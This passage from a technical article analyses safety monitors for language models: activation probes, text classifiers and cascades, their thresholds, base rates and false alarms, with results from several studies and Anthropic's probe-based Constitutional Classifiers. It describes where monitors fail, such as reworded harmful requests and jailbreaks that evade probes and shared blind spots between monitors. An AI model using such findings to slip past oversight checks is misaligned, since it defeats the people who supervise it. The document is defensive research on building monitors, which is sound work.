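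The probes in the last row came closest to a usable monitor. Schwarz fitted them on a larger collection with 24 categories of harmful requests and 19 of harmless ones. On the part of that collection he used to set the thresholds, they wrongly flagged one of 479 harmless requests, or 0.2%. Their false positive rate on the matched pairs was at least 60 times as high. On his three other sets of pairs, they flagged a smaller share of legitimate requests, 5% to 14%, but detected 56% to 91% of harmful ones.

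Schwarz reviewed and labelled the pairs himself. A language model that later labelled each request separately agreed with him in 94% of cases, and leaving out the disputed pairs hardly changed the results. The pairs don't show how often such requests occur on any real service, but if only 1% of benign requests on the general chat service resembled them, the original Llama probe would wrongly flag nearly 10,000 of every million requests, about 100 times the number of harmful requests.

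### Thresholds that don't carry over

A threshold chosen on benign requests gives more control over false positives, but only for requests like those in the calibration set. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared 38 activation monitors on 15 open models. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many benign prompts as the model refused. A monitor that caught more harmful prompts than the model refused would then do so without raising more false alarms.

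Mishra and colleagues' results depended on which benign prompts they used to set the threshold. When they used harmless instructions with a few alarming words, probes trained on 2,000 examples of each class caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did. But at that threshold, a linear probe flagged 59% of a second benign set, harmless requests written in the style of jailbreak attempts, while the models refused only 4% of them. When they set the threshold on the second set instead, the probes caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did.

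The probes had learned to ignore alarming words, probably because their benign training data included many prompts that contained them. The second set resembled that data less. An operator who calibrated on the first set would have thought the probes a large improvement, but they would have blocked more than half of users' harmless requests that resembled the second set.

Gao found a smaller failure of the same kind in monitors for agents, even though the calibration followed a strict statistical procedure. In these tests, malicious instructions were hidden in tool results, and a false alarm on any of ten attempts counted against the whole case. This is a different risk from harmful requests by users, but the problem of setting a threshold is the same.

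To keep false alarms below 10%, Gao took 100 calibration cases with safe attempts and used the fifth-highest score as the threshold. If new cases came from the same distribution, this threshold would keep the false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. But a monitor that read the activation at the last token raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). A monitor that read only the text and one that combined text and activation both reached 20.0%.

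If calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms in 75 would have been about 0.2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The test used different user tasks from calibration, and the benign scores evidently differed too. The text-only monitor failed in the same way, so better access to the model's internal state would not have prevented the failure.

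The false alarms were also spread unevenly across tasks. At the stricter 5% setting, the text-only monitor raised two false alarms, a rate of 2.7%. Both occurred in tasks that used Slack, a workplace messaging service, where the rate was 14.3%. The sample is small, but a company that used agents mainly in Slack could not rely on the overall rate.

Calibration can also make a threshold too strict. A threshold meant to keep false alarms under 5% gave 1.0% on a benchmark of high-stakes inputs and 1.8% on a refusal-prediction test. Users had fewer interruptions than planned, but the monitors also caught fewer of the inputs they were meant to flag than they could have with a 5% false alarm rate.

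Some detection failures have little to do with the budget. The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 missed all 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting and caught only four at the 10% setting. It raised no false alarms in the 75 test cases at either setting.

### How many benign examples a threshold needs

An operator needs enough benign cases to know that a threshold respects its false alarm limit, and Gao applies a standard bound to calculate the minimum. Suppose that an operator scores m independent benign cases and uses the highest score as the threshold. The true false positive rate exceeds the limit α only if none of the m cases fell in the top share α of all benign scores. The chance of that is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep it at 5% or less, the operator needs

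m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

| Limit on false positives | Minimum number of benign cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Gao fell short of this minimum on a benchmark of agents that use a web-based business application. Only 23 independent benign templates were available for calibration, too few for even a 10% limit. The rule therefore set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms, so reporting its false positive rate as 0% would have been accurate but misleading.

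An operator with only the minimum number of benign cases misses some harmful requests that a larger sample would let it catch. If the threshold is the highest of 59 benign scores, the false positive rate averages about 1.7% over repeated samples, a third of the 5% limit. The operator needs a threshold this strict because, with only 59 cases, it can't rule out that a looser one would exceed the limit. With more cases, it can set the threshold at the second- or third-highest score and catch more harmful requests.

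The cases must also be independent, so 3,000 questions from ten security analysts contain much less information than one question from each of 3,000 people.

The general chat service could easily collect 2,995 ordinary requests, but rarer kinds of benign work are harder to cover. If Kramár and colleagues did have 149 benign security questions, that would be too few to certify any limit below 2% for security work, even if the probe flagged none of them. A limit of 0.1% could hold for the whole service and still give almost no information about the people most likely to trigger the monitor.

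### Harmful requests that the model would refuse anyway

Detection rates depend on the mix of harmful requests, just as false positive rates depend on the mix of benign ones. Whether the model would have answered a harmful request matters especially, because blocking a request it would have refused anyway prevents little or no harm.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured detection separately for the two groups. He tested 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three wordings with the same aim. For each version, he drew eight replies from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted the request as answered if at least one reply complied. He fixed each monitor's threshold at the level that flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Repeating the calibration with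 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M gave the same pattern.

At these thresholds, in the wording that the model answered most often, the monitors caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. A linear probe on the model's activations caught 67% of the refused requests and 21% of the answered ones, while a more complex probe caught 71% and 22%. The linear probe's AUROC for this wording was 0.91, which does not show this difference in catch rates.

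Karne checked whether answered requests were milder, in which case the model and the monitors would both be right to let more of them through. He used 344 requests that the model refused in the bluntest version but answered in another. Two automated graders, judging the replies against the original request, agreed that 297 of the requests (86%) had received at least one harmful answer. When he pooled the results of the study's four text classifiers, the gap also appeared in every category of harm, although it was sometimes small.

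An operator therefore has two base rates to consider: the share of requests that are harmful, and the share that are harmful and that the model would answer. The next table applies the linear probe's results to a million requests on the general chat service, 100 of them harmful. It compares the wording Gemma answered most often with one it usually refused.

| | Wording the model answered 53% of the time | Wording the model answered 11% of the time |
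|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the model would answer | 53 | 11 |
| … of which the probe catches | 11 | 4 |
| Harmful requests the model would refuse | 47 | 89 |
| … of which the probe catches | 32 | 75 |
| All harmful requests caught | 43 | 79 |
| Benign requests flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The probe catches 43 harmful requests in the first column and 79 in the second, so by the usual measure it does much better in the second. But it prevents 11 harmful answers in the first column and only four in the second. About one flag in 900 prevents a harmful answer in the first column, compared with about one in 2,600 in the second.

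To decide whether to block a request, the operator should therefore use the base rate of harmful requests that the model would answer and the detection rate for those requests. Using the overall figures from the second column would overstate the benefit of blocking by a factor of about twenty. For decisions about an account, the base rate of all harmful requests is more useful, because someone who keeps asking for malware is suspicious even if the model keeps refusing.

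The base rate of answered harmful requests also depends on the model. Gemma answered 340 requests in one wording, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 482 in the same wording. An operator who switched from Gemma to Qwen could see harmful answers rise by more than 40%, even if the users and their requests stayed the same.

Mishra and colleagues found that, at the false alarm rate of each model's own refusals, monitors that read the activation just before the reply caught 44% of reworded harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the refusals. These are medians over 15 models, and the median gain within a model was smaller, about 7 percentage points. A monitor of the same design that read the activation at the end of the user's message caught only 23%.

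The activation just before the reply reflects the model's decision about whether to refuse. Of the 38 monitors, those that beat the refusals had the scores that most closely followed their model's decisions. Such a monitor can catch requests that the model nearly refused, but it is unlikely to catch one that the model is fully willing to answer.

Part of the gain may come from the labels. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In a check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had classed as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. Karne used a language model to judge the replies and had people confirm its labels, so his results are less prone to this error. But his study counts a request as answered if one of eight replies was harmful, so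 more requests count as answered than would if each user asked only once.

### What a base-rate correction can repair

A base-rate correction accounts for only part of what changes when the Gemini probe moves to a new platform. Suppose an operator moves the version that weights misses more heavily from the general chat service to the vetted platform for security teams. The chat service has no security work in its traffic, while half of the benign requests on the vetted platform are security questions.

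| | Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat service | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 1 in 78 |
| Vetted platform, corrected for the base rate only | 1 in 100,000 | 0.7% | 1 in 770 |
| Vetted platform, with its actual benign traffic | 1 in 100,000 | 3.7% | 1 in 4,050 |

The correction predicts the first tenfold drop exactly, but not the further fivefold drop, which occurs because the probe flags a larger share of the platform's benign requests. The operator could calculate the right precision by measuring the false positive rate on the platform's own traffic, but the probe would still flag 3.7% of legitimate requests, up from the original 0.7%. The version with the lower weight on misses would flag 1.1% but would miss about twice as many short attacks.

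The base rate explains why so few of the Gemini probe's flags would be correct on ordinary traffic, and why operators with the same costs should choose different weightings. It can't explain the false positives on Schwarz's matched pairs, the 59% that Mishra and colleagues measured on a second benign set, or the doubling of Gao's alarm budget. The benign requests changed in all three cases, while the harmful requests changed in the case where Karne found a gap. Adding a constant to every score wouldn't correct any of these errors, because the probe's likelihood ratios are wrong for the new traffic.

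Retraining can help, but only with the right examples. When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, the average of their two error rates fell to between 4% and 11% on held-out pairs, though recurring wording in the pairs probably contributed to the drop.

Adding hard negatives (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones) alone can make a monitor much worse at detecting harmful requests. Karne fine-tuned a text classifier on 450 harmful requests in their original wording, together with ordinary chats, and reset its threshold to flag 1% of WildChat. The classifier then flagged 13.7% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 0.4% before fine-tuning. Adding 1,350 hard negatives lowered this to 9.6%, but detection of harmful requests that Gemma would answer fell from 42% to 4%. The classifier had apparently learned to treat the style of the added prompts as a sign of safety.

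A more careful mixture worked better. Karne gave the classifier harmful and harmless examples in the same range of styles, and penalised it for changing its scores on harmless text. The classifier caught 88% of the harmful requests that the model would answer, while flagging 4.8% of the XSTest prompts. That is still 12 times the original classifier's rate on XSTest, even though both classifiers flag 1% of WildChat.

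## Cascade experiments: passing suspicious cases to a costlier classifier

A monitor that refuses every request it flags needs a very low false positive rate, which few probes maintain when the traffic changes. In a cascade, the probe can be less precise because it only passes suspicious requests to a more compute-intensive classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm from the probe uses some computation but does not by itself cause a refusal. The operator can therefore set a low threshold for the probe and miss fewer harmful requests.

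### How the first stage raises the base rate

Suppose the first stage escalates 98% of harmful requests and 5.5% of benign ones. Escalation then multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 0.98/0.055, or about 18. Suppose also that the second stage detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of benign ones, so its flag multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.005, or 190. If the two stages make their errors independently, escalation and a second-stage flag together multiply the odds by about 3,400. The table shows the results for a million requests on each example platform.

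| | Vetted platform | General chat service | Anonymous service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Harmful requests escalated | 9.8 | 98 | 9,800 |
| Benign requests escalated | 55,000 | 55,000 | 54,450 |
| Base rate among escalated requests | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 560 | 15% |
| Harmful requests flagged by the second stage | 9.3 | 93 | 9,310 |
| Benign requests flagged by the second stage | 275 | 275 | 272 |
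| Final precision | 3% | 25% | 97% |

If the second stage checked all the traffic on the general chat service by itself, its precision would be 1.9% and it would run a million times instead of about 55,000. The cascade uses less compute and is more precise, but its detection rate is two percentage points lower.

The cascade improves precision only to the extent that the two stages make different errors on benign requests. The second stage alone would wrongly flag 0.5% of benign requests, or about 5,000 in a million. If the two stages' errors are independent, the first stage escalates only 275 of these. If it escalated all 5,000, final precision would fall to 0.2% on the vetted platform, 1.8% on the general chat service and 65% on the anonymous service. The first stage would still save computation, but it would no longer improve precision. Independence matters much less for detection. With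 detection rates of 98% and 95%, the cascade catches between 93% and 95% of harmful requests, however the two stages' misses overlap.

The two stages' errors become dependent if both tend to wrongly flag the same kind of benign request. The main Gemini probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that Kramár and colleagues used as a second stage, both flag benign security questions far more often than ordinary prompts. If a tenth of benign traffic is security questions, Flash would flag 1.7% of all benign requests at the rates given earlier. But it would flag 7.4% of the benign requests that the probe flags, because about half of those would be security questions. This calculation still treats errors as independent within each kind of request, so the real figure could be higher.

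An operator therefore has to calibrate the second stage on escalated traffic, by running the first stage on benign requests and setting the second threshold on the ones it escalates. To show with 95% confidence that the second stage wrongly flags at most 0.5% of these, the operator needs at least 598 escalated benign cases, which requires running about 11,000 benign requests through the first stage. The base-rate correction added to the second stage's log-odds also changes. On the general chat service, it is −6.3, the log-odds of 1 in 560, instead of −9.2.

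The second stage's workload changes with the platform's base rate. If the base rate is π, the first stage escalates 5.5% + 92.5% × π of the traffic, which is 5.5% on the vetted platform and the general chat service and 6.4% on the anonymous service. If a wave of attacks made one request in ten harmful, the share would rise to nearly 15%, and a second stage with little spare capacity would fall behind during the attacks.

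When harm is rare, the mix of benign requests affects the second classifier's workload more than the base rate does. Karne set several monitors to flag 1% of prompts from WildChat, and the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. A company that moved one of these monitors from the first service to the second would need 2.0 to 3.6 times the second-stage capacity for the same amount of traffic.

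### One threshold or a middle band

The simplest cascade has one threshold at the first stage. The system answers every request that scores below it and escalates the rest, so only the second stage can refuse. A harmful request that the first stage clears never gets another check.

A middle-band cascade has two thresholds. The system answers requests that score below the lower one, refuses those that score above the upper one, and passes the rest to the second classifier. This saves the compute needed to confirm obvious cases, but if a benign request scores above the upper threshold, the system refuses it without a second check.

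The least-cost rule shows where both thresholds should go. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, corrected for the base rate. Let f be the second stage's false positive rate and m its miss rate, both measured on escalated traffic, and let c be the cost of one escalation. As before, answering costs p · C_FN on average and refusing costs (1 − p) · C_FP. Escalating costs

c + p · m · C_FN + (1 − p) · f · C_FP.

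If c is small enough to ignore, escalating is the cheapest of the three when

f / (1 − m) × C_FP / C_FN < p / (1 − p) < (1 − f) / m × C_FP / C_FN.

Without a second stage, the operator would refuse requests whose odds of being malicious exceed C_FP / C_FN. The band of requests sent to the second stage extends on both sides of this threshold and covers those for which the second stage's verdict could change the decision. A more accurate second stage widens the band.

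For given weights on misses and false positives, these limits are fixed probabilities. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false positive and the second stage has the error rates above, the band runs from a probability of 0.05% to 67%. The raw scores that correspond to these probabilities depend on the base rate.

| Raw score on balanced data | Vetted platform | General chat service | Anonymous service |
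|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate above | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Refuse without escalating above | 0.999995 | 0.99995 | 0.995 |

A tenfold fall in the base rate raises both thresholds on the probe's weighted sum by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. An operator who kept the anonymous service's thresholds on the general chat service would escalate far too many requests and refuse requests with only about a 2% chance of being harmful.

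The upper threshold for the general chat service requires a likelihood ratio of about 20,000, which is very hard to verify. Even if a fifth of harmful requests scored above the threshold, at most one benign request in 100,000 could. Verifying that rate would take about 300,000 benign requests, with none scoring above the threshold. A single threshold is therefore usually the realistic choice where harm is rare. A middle band is more useful on a platform like the anonymous service, where a likelihood ratio of about 200 is enough to refuse a request without a second check.

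The cost of escalation narrows the band. If a human reviews cases at the second stage and each review costs a tenth as much as a false refusal, the lower limit rises from 0.05% to 1.1% and the upper limit falls from 67% to 60%.

The whole band moves down when misses are much worse than false positives. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the upper limit is 0.2%. On the anonymous service, the average request has a 1% chance of being harmful, so the operator would refuse it without escalating, because a second stage that misses 5% of harmful requests can't make answering safe enough.

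### Routing by the probe's uncertainty

In an early cascade of this type, McKenzie and colleagues combined a probe with a language model to detect high-stakes conversations. They ranked all inputs by the probe's score, sent the k% closest to the median to the language model, and averaged the two scores for those inputs. The rest kept the probe's score.

The cascade usually matched the language model's ranking accuracy with a third to half of the computation. For example, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model did as well when it checked the 40% of inputs nearest the median as when it checked all of them. Even a 1-billion-parameter model that was less accurate than the probe improved the results, which suggests that the two made different errors. No cascade beat the strongest monitor, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, but some came close with much less computation.

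The routing rule, however, depends on the base rate of the test sets. Half of their inputs were high-stakes, so the median score lies roughly where the two classes meet. On the general chat service, the median request is ordinary and benign. If harmful requests scored in the top 1% of traffic, k would have to reach 98% before the rule sent any of them to the language model. The averaged scores would also need a new threshold.

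McKenzie and colleagues point out that a false positive rate of 20% to 40% can be acceptable in a first filter, and that their probes detect many more cases at those rates than at 1%. This is reasonable when the second stage uses little compute. But a filter that escalates 20% of benign requests can raise the odds that a request is harmful at most fivefold, and one that escalates 40% at most 2.5-fold, so the second stage must supply nearly all the precision.

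Later designs also escalate uncertain cases. *D^2-Monitor* (2026) is built for diffusion language models, which write text by refining it over many steps. It adds up signs that a simple probe is uncertain across those steps and passes the input to a stronger probe if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold controls how much computation the monitor uses, since raising it sends fewer inputs to the stronger probe.

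Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built the whole cascade into one probe. It starts as a linear probe and can add further terms to the weighted sum. The second term uses products of two activation entries, the third uses products of three, and so on up to five. The researchers trained the terms one at a time and froze the earlier ones, so the probe still works if it stops early. After each term, it converts the running sum into a score and stops if the score is below τ or above 1 − τ, where τ is a chosen threshold below 0.5.

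On WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, this early stopping often performed as well as computing all five terms for every prompt, while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe. But even computing all five terms improved little on the linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate. For activations from Google's Gemma 3, the score rose from 88.0 with the linear probe to 88.9 with all five terms, and across four models the gain ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 points. Saving computation matters less here than in a cascade with a separate language model, because a linear probe already uses so little.

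Using a symmetric range around 0.5 also assumes that harmful and benign requests are about equally common. With τ = 0.1, the classifier stops at a score of 0.9 and treats the request as clearly harmful, even on the general chat service. There, a score of 0.9 calibrated on balanced data corresponds to a risk of only about 0.09%. F1 also depends on the base rate. The example monitor from earlier sections has an F1 of 95 on balanced data and 15 on the general chat service.

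### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade for detecting cyberattack requests, in which their selected probe scored each request and a prompted Gemini model classified those with scores in a middle band. They first used a band symmetric around the probe's decision threshold, then let its upper and lower thresholds move separately. A symmetric band does not account for the different consequences of false positives and misses.

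Their procedure for choosing the thresholds starts by sending every validation prompt to the language model. It then reassigns prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, labelling the lowest-scoring ones benign and the highest-scoring ones attacks. Each step takes prompts from whichever end adds less weighted error per language-model call saved. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right where the language model is wrong. Repeating this until the probe handles every prompt gives the lowest error the method can reach for each number of language-model calls. If the allowed number of calls falls between two of these points, the system can choose at random between the two neighbouring pairs of thresholds.

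With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade's error was lowest when it deferred about 8% of prompts, and was then lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly 1/50 of its cost. These two results probably describe different points on the cost-error curve, since the probe's cost is negligible and deferring 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all to Flash.

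Sending more than the best share of cases to Flash made the cascade worse. This is plausible because each monitor was better at some kinds of attack. The probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), while Flash missed 8.7%. Flash missed fewer of the attacks spread over several turns (13.5%, compared with 26.3% for the probe) and fewer of those disguised by a language model (20.7%, compared with 42.5%). At every cost level, using Flash as the second-stage model gave a lower error than using the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro.

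The error bars are wide and overlap for most points on the cost curves. The best deferral rate was also chosen using the test results, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it would on new data. The evidence that a cascade can match Flash at a small fraction of its cost is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate than Flash.

The 8% figure is a poor basis for planning capacity. Attacks make up nearly 40% of the prompts in the main test sets, far more than in live traffic, so the share that falls in the band could differ considerably in production. The thresholds also depend on the fixed error weights, so both thresholds would have to rise on a platform where individual errors were just as harmful but attacks were rarer.

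### Escalating where the second stage helps

A probe's uncertainty is an imperfect reason to escalate, because the second classifier may be no better on the uncertain cases. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from tests of high-stakes detection. In the first, a probe correctly gave a routine report on a wrist scan a low score of 0.05, but uncertainty routing sent it to a language model, which wrongly classified it as high-stakes with near certainty. In the second, the probe wrongly classified a request for ways to damage a car as low-stakes with high confidence, so the same routing rule did not escalate it, although the language model would have corrected the mistake.

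Their method trains another probe to predict how much the second stage would improve the decision. For an input x whose correct label is y, the value of escalating is

v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x),

where the two terms are the probabilities that the second stage (the "expert") and the first-stage probe give to the correct label. A positive value means that the expert's score is closer to the truth. Since nobody knows the correct label of a live request, the extra probe estimates v from the activations, and the system escalates if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

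Pona and colleagues tested this on four datasets with a probe on a small Llama model. When the cascade could escalate up to 35% of inputs to a much stronger Gemma model, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with McKenzie and colleagues' routing by uncertainty. When the expert model receiving the escalated inputs was worse than the probe on average, the gain was 6.6 points. The method still identified some inputs on which the weak expert helped, and it stopped escalating at about 35% even when the budget allowed more, whereas routing by uncertainty always uses the whole budget.

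The threshold comes with a statistical guarantee on either the escalation rate or the accuracy. The operator can limit the share of inputs escalated and use the method to maximize accuracy within that limit, or set a minimum accuracy and use it to minimize escalations. To enforce an escalation limit, the method tests candidate thresholds on labelled calibration data, from strictest to loosest, and stops when it can no longer rule out that the true escalation rate exceeds the limit.

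Both guarantees held in repeated random splits of the data. With a 30% budget and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the basic version exceeded the budget in 8.6% of 500 splits with the strong expert. With a required accuracy of 80%, the method fell short in 5.6% of splits, compared with 43.6% for simply choosing a threshold that met the target on the calibration data. However, the method escalated 45% of inputs on average, compared with 21% for the simpler approach, and in a third of the splits it found no threshold it could certify.

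### Whether the guarantee survives a change of base rate

The guarantees require the calibration data and the live data to come from the same distribution. Half the examples in each of the four datasets were high-stakes, so a guarantee calibrated on them would not automatically hold on any of the example platforms.

The escalation rate is an average over harmful and benign requests. If the rate is 30% on a balanced calibration set, the rate for benign requests could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Almost every request on the general chat service is benign, so the actual escalation rate there could be twice the guaranteed limit. This would happen if the second stage were most useful for correcting the probe's false alarms. If it were most useful for catching missed attacks, the rate would fall far below the limit.

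The operator can easily restore the budget guarantee by recalibrating the escalation threshold on unlabelled traffic from the platform itself, because checking whether a request exceeds the threshold doesn't require its label. Choosing the most accurate threshold within the budget still requires labels.

The accuracy guarantee is harder to carry over, because a guarantee of overall accuracy gives almost no protection where harm is rare. On balanced data, 80% accuracy means that the false positive rate and the miss rate average 20%. If the cascade wrongly flagged 40% of benign inputs and missed no harmful ones, its accuracy on the general chat service would be about 60%. If it instead missed 40% of harmful inputs and raised no false alarms, its accuracy there would be more than 99.99%.

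Separate limits on the false positive rate and the miss rate would hold at any base rate, provided the mix of requests within each class stayed the same. Pona and colleagues' framework allows other measures of error, so an operator could calibrate the false positive limit on benign examples and the miss limit on harmful ones. The cascade would have to satisfy both limits, and the operator would need enough harmful examples to certify the limit on misses.

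Even separate limits can fail when the requests within a class change. With a 20% budget and the strong expert, the method escalated about 32% of the conversations in a dataset on online harm but only 8% of clinical notes, although both datasets had the same balance of classes. A platform that received only conversations like those in the online harm dataset would exceed the budget by more than half, without any change in the base rate.

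### Testing whether the stages make the same mistakes

Karne's experiments measure how often monitors make the same errors. He tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors, four that read text and three that read activations, on the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in a softer wording. For each pair, he counted the requests that both monitors missed and compared the count with the number expected if their misses were independent.

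Fifteen of the 21 pairs of monitors missed more requests together than expected if their errors were independent. The excess was mostly small. In the most extreme case, two text classifiers, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, both missed 203 requests, compared with 180 expected. The expected number fell outside the 95% interval for only four pairs, so the results are evidence that some monitors tend to miss the same requests, but not that they always fail together.

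Karne also tested pairs that flag a request if either monitor does. To keep each pair's false positive rate at 1%, he had to make both thresholds stricter, and no pair then beat the best single monitor. That monitor, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 requests, while the best pair missed 163. When he averaged the two monitors' rankings instead, one pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard, missing 133. A combination of all seven monitors missed 184.

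Unlike this either-flags rule, an escalation cascade refuses a request only if both stages flag it. Its precision depends on how many false alarms the stages share, which can be worked out from Karne's results. Each monitor flagged about 100 of the same 10,000 WildChat prompts. If their false alarms were independent, two monitors would share about one flagged prompt. But pairs of a trained probe and a text classifier flagged only 170 to 180 different prompts, so each pair shared 20 to 30.

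A text classifier placed behind one of these probes would therefore wrongly flag 20% to 30% of the benign prompts that the probe escalated, compared with 1% of benign prompts in ordinary traffic. Even if it caught every harmful request escalated to it, its flag would multiply the odds of harm by only 3 to 5, rather than 100. The true overlap in false alarms may be smaller. Karne removed conversations already marked as toxic but didn't have people check the whole benign set, so some of the shared flags could be harmful prompts that both monitors caught.

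Real first stages may also detect less than the 98% assumed at the start. When Karne loosened the thresholds to flag 5% of benign prompts, the linear probe caught 53% of the 344 requests and a more complex probe caught 62%. These requests are unusually difficult, but they are also where a monitor matters most. The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so a cascade built on these probes could catch at most 62% of them at that setting. Escalating 10% of benign prompts would raise the limit to 73% but about double the second-stage workload.

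## Deployed systems: flag rates in production and safeguards that differ by user

Anthropic ran a cascade with an activation probe on a month of live traffic and reported a flag rate of 0.05%. That figure puts an upper limit on the system's false positive rate but leaves its precision almost unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI also apply different safeguards to different users of the same model, so the base rate of malicious use depends partly on which users a company admits and how attackers react.

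### From the first Constitutional Classifiers to a probe cascade

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block. The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham and colleagues report that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. They write that the added computing costs and the refusals limited its use in practice.

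The first redesign replaced the old pair of classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation. The next version was a cascade of two language models, in which a small one screened every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The small model still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computation because it had to process every exchange from scratch. A linear probe on the guarded model's activations removes nearly all of that computation.

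In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two log-odds:

final z = 0.55 × probe z + 0.45 × classifier z.

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −6, their weighted sum is −0.5, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a positive probe score. Because the weights add up to 1, the result is an average, and two scores of 0.99 (z = 4.6) give a combined score of 0.99. If the two scores were independent evidence, Bayes' rule would add their z values to get 9.2, or a score of 0.9999. The average still ranks requests well, and an operator can set a threshold anywhere on its scale. But an operator who wanted a probability of harm would have to recalibrate the average before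 adding a base-rate correction.

Averaging the probe and the external classifier helped in tests on recorded jailbreaks, where the two ranked different attempts as worst more often than two external classifiers did. Karne's finding that probes and text classifiers share many false alarms is compatible with this result because it concerns benign requests.

The trial on live traffic ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was a shadow deployment, which normally means a system scores real traffic without controlling what users receive. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage confirmed about one in 110 escalations. The table compares this system with its predecessors.

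| System | Computation (two-classifier system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe cascade uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier and about an eighth as much as the earlier cascade. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is 0.8%.

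Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The new rate is about a third lower than that of the two-classifier system in the table, but more than a third higher than that of the earlier cascade. The systems guarded different models, so their traffic may have differed too. Still, the probe's clearest benefit is that it uses less compute.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. They found one such attack on the probe cascade, after 30 hours, and none that worked on all eight questions. One success in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate in the table, but testers would find one or none about 15% of the time if the probe cascade were as vulnerable as the two-classifier system. This rate also does not give a detection rate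 for ordinary harmful requests, because many attempts fail when the model itself refuses or gives a useless answer, and because the testers were looking for a method that worked repeatedly.

### What a flag rate of 0.05% reveals

A monitor with a flag rate of 0.05% flags 500 of every million exchanges. Even if all 500 flags are wrong, the false positive rate is only about 0.05%. If all of them are right, the base rate is 0.05% divided by the detection rate, or about 1 in 1,800 at a detection rate of 90%. The actual rates lie somewhere between these extremes, and precision ranges from 0% in the first case to 100% in the second.

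| Base rate, if the system detects 90% | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 491 | 0.049% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 410 | 0.041% | 18% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 450 | 50 | 0.005% | 90% |

The limit on the false positive rate is more certain than the limit on the base rate because it requires no assumption about the detection rate. If the system catches only 10% of harmful exchanges, the limit on the base rate rises to 1 in 200. Anthropic's best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a test set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges, which suggests it detects far more than 10%. But the people who wrote those attacks were not trying to evade it.

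Anthropic's summary presents the 0.05% as a false positive rate, the refusal rate "on harmless queries", whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as a flag rate, the proportion of all queries refused. On either reading, the refusal rate for harmless queries is at most about 0.05%. The difference matters a great deal for precision, because under the summary's definition every flag is a mistake.

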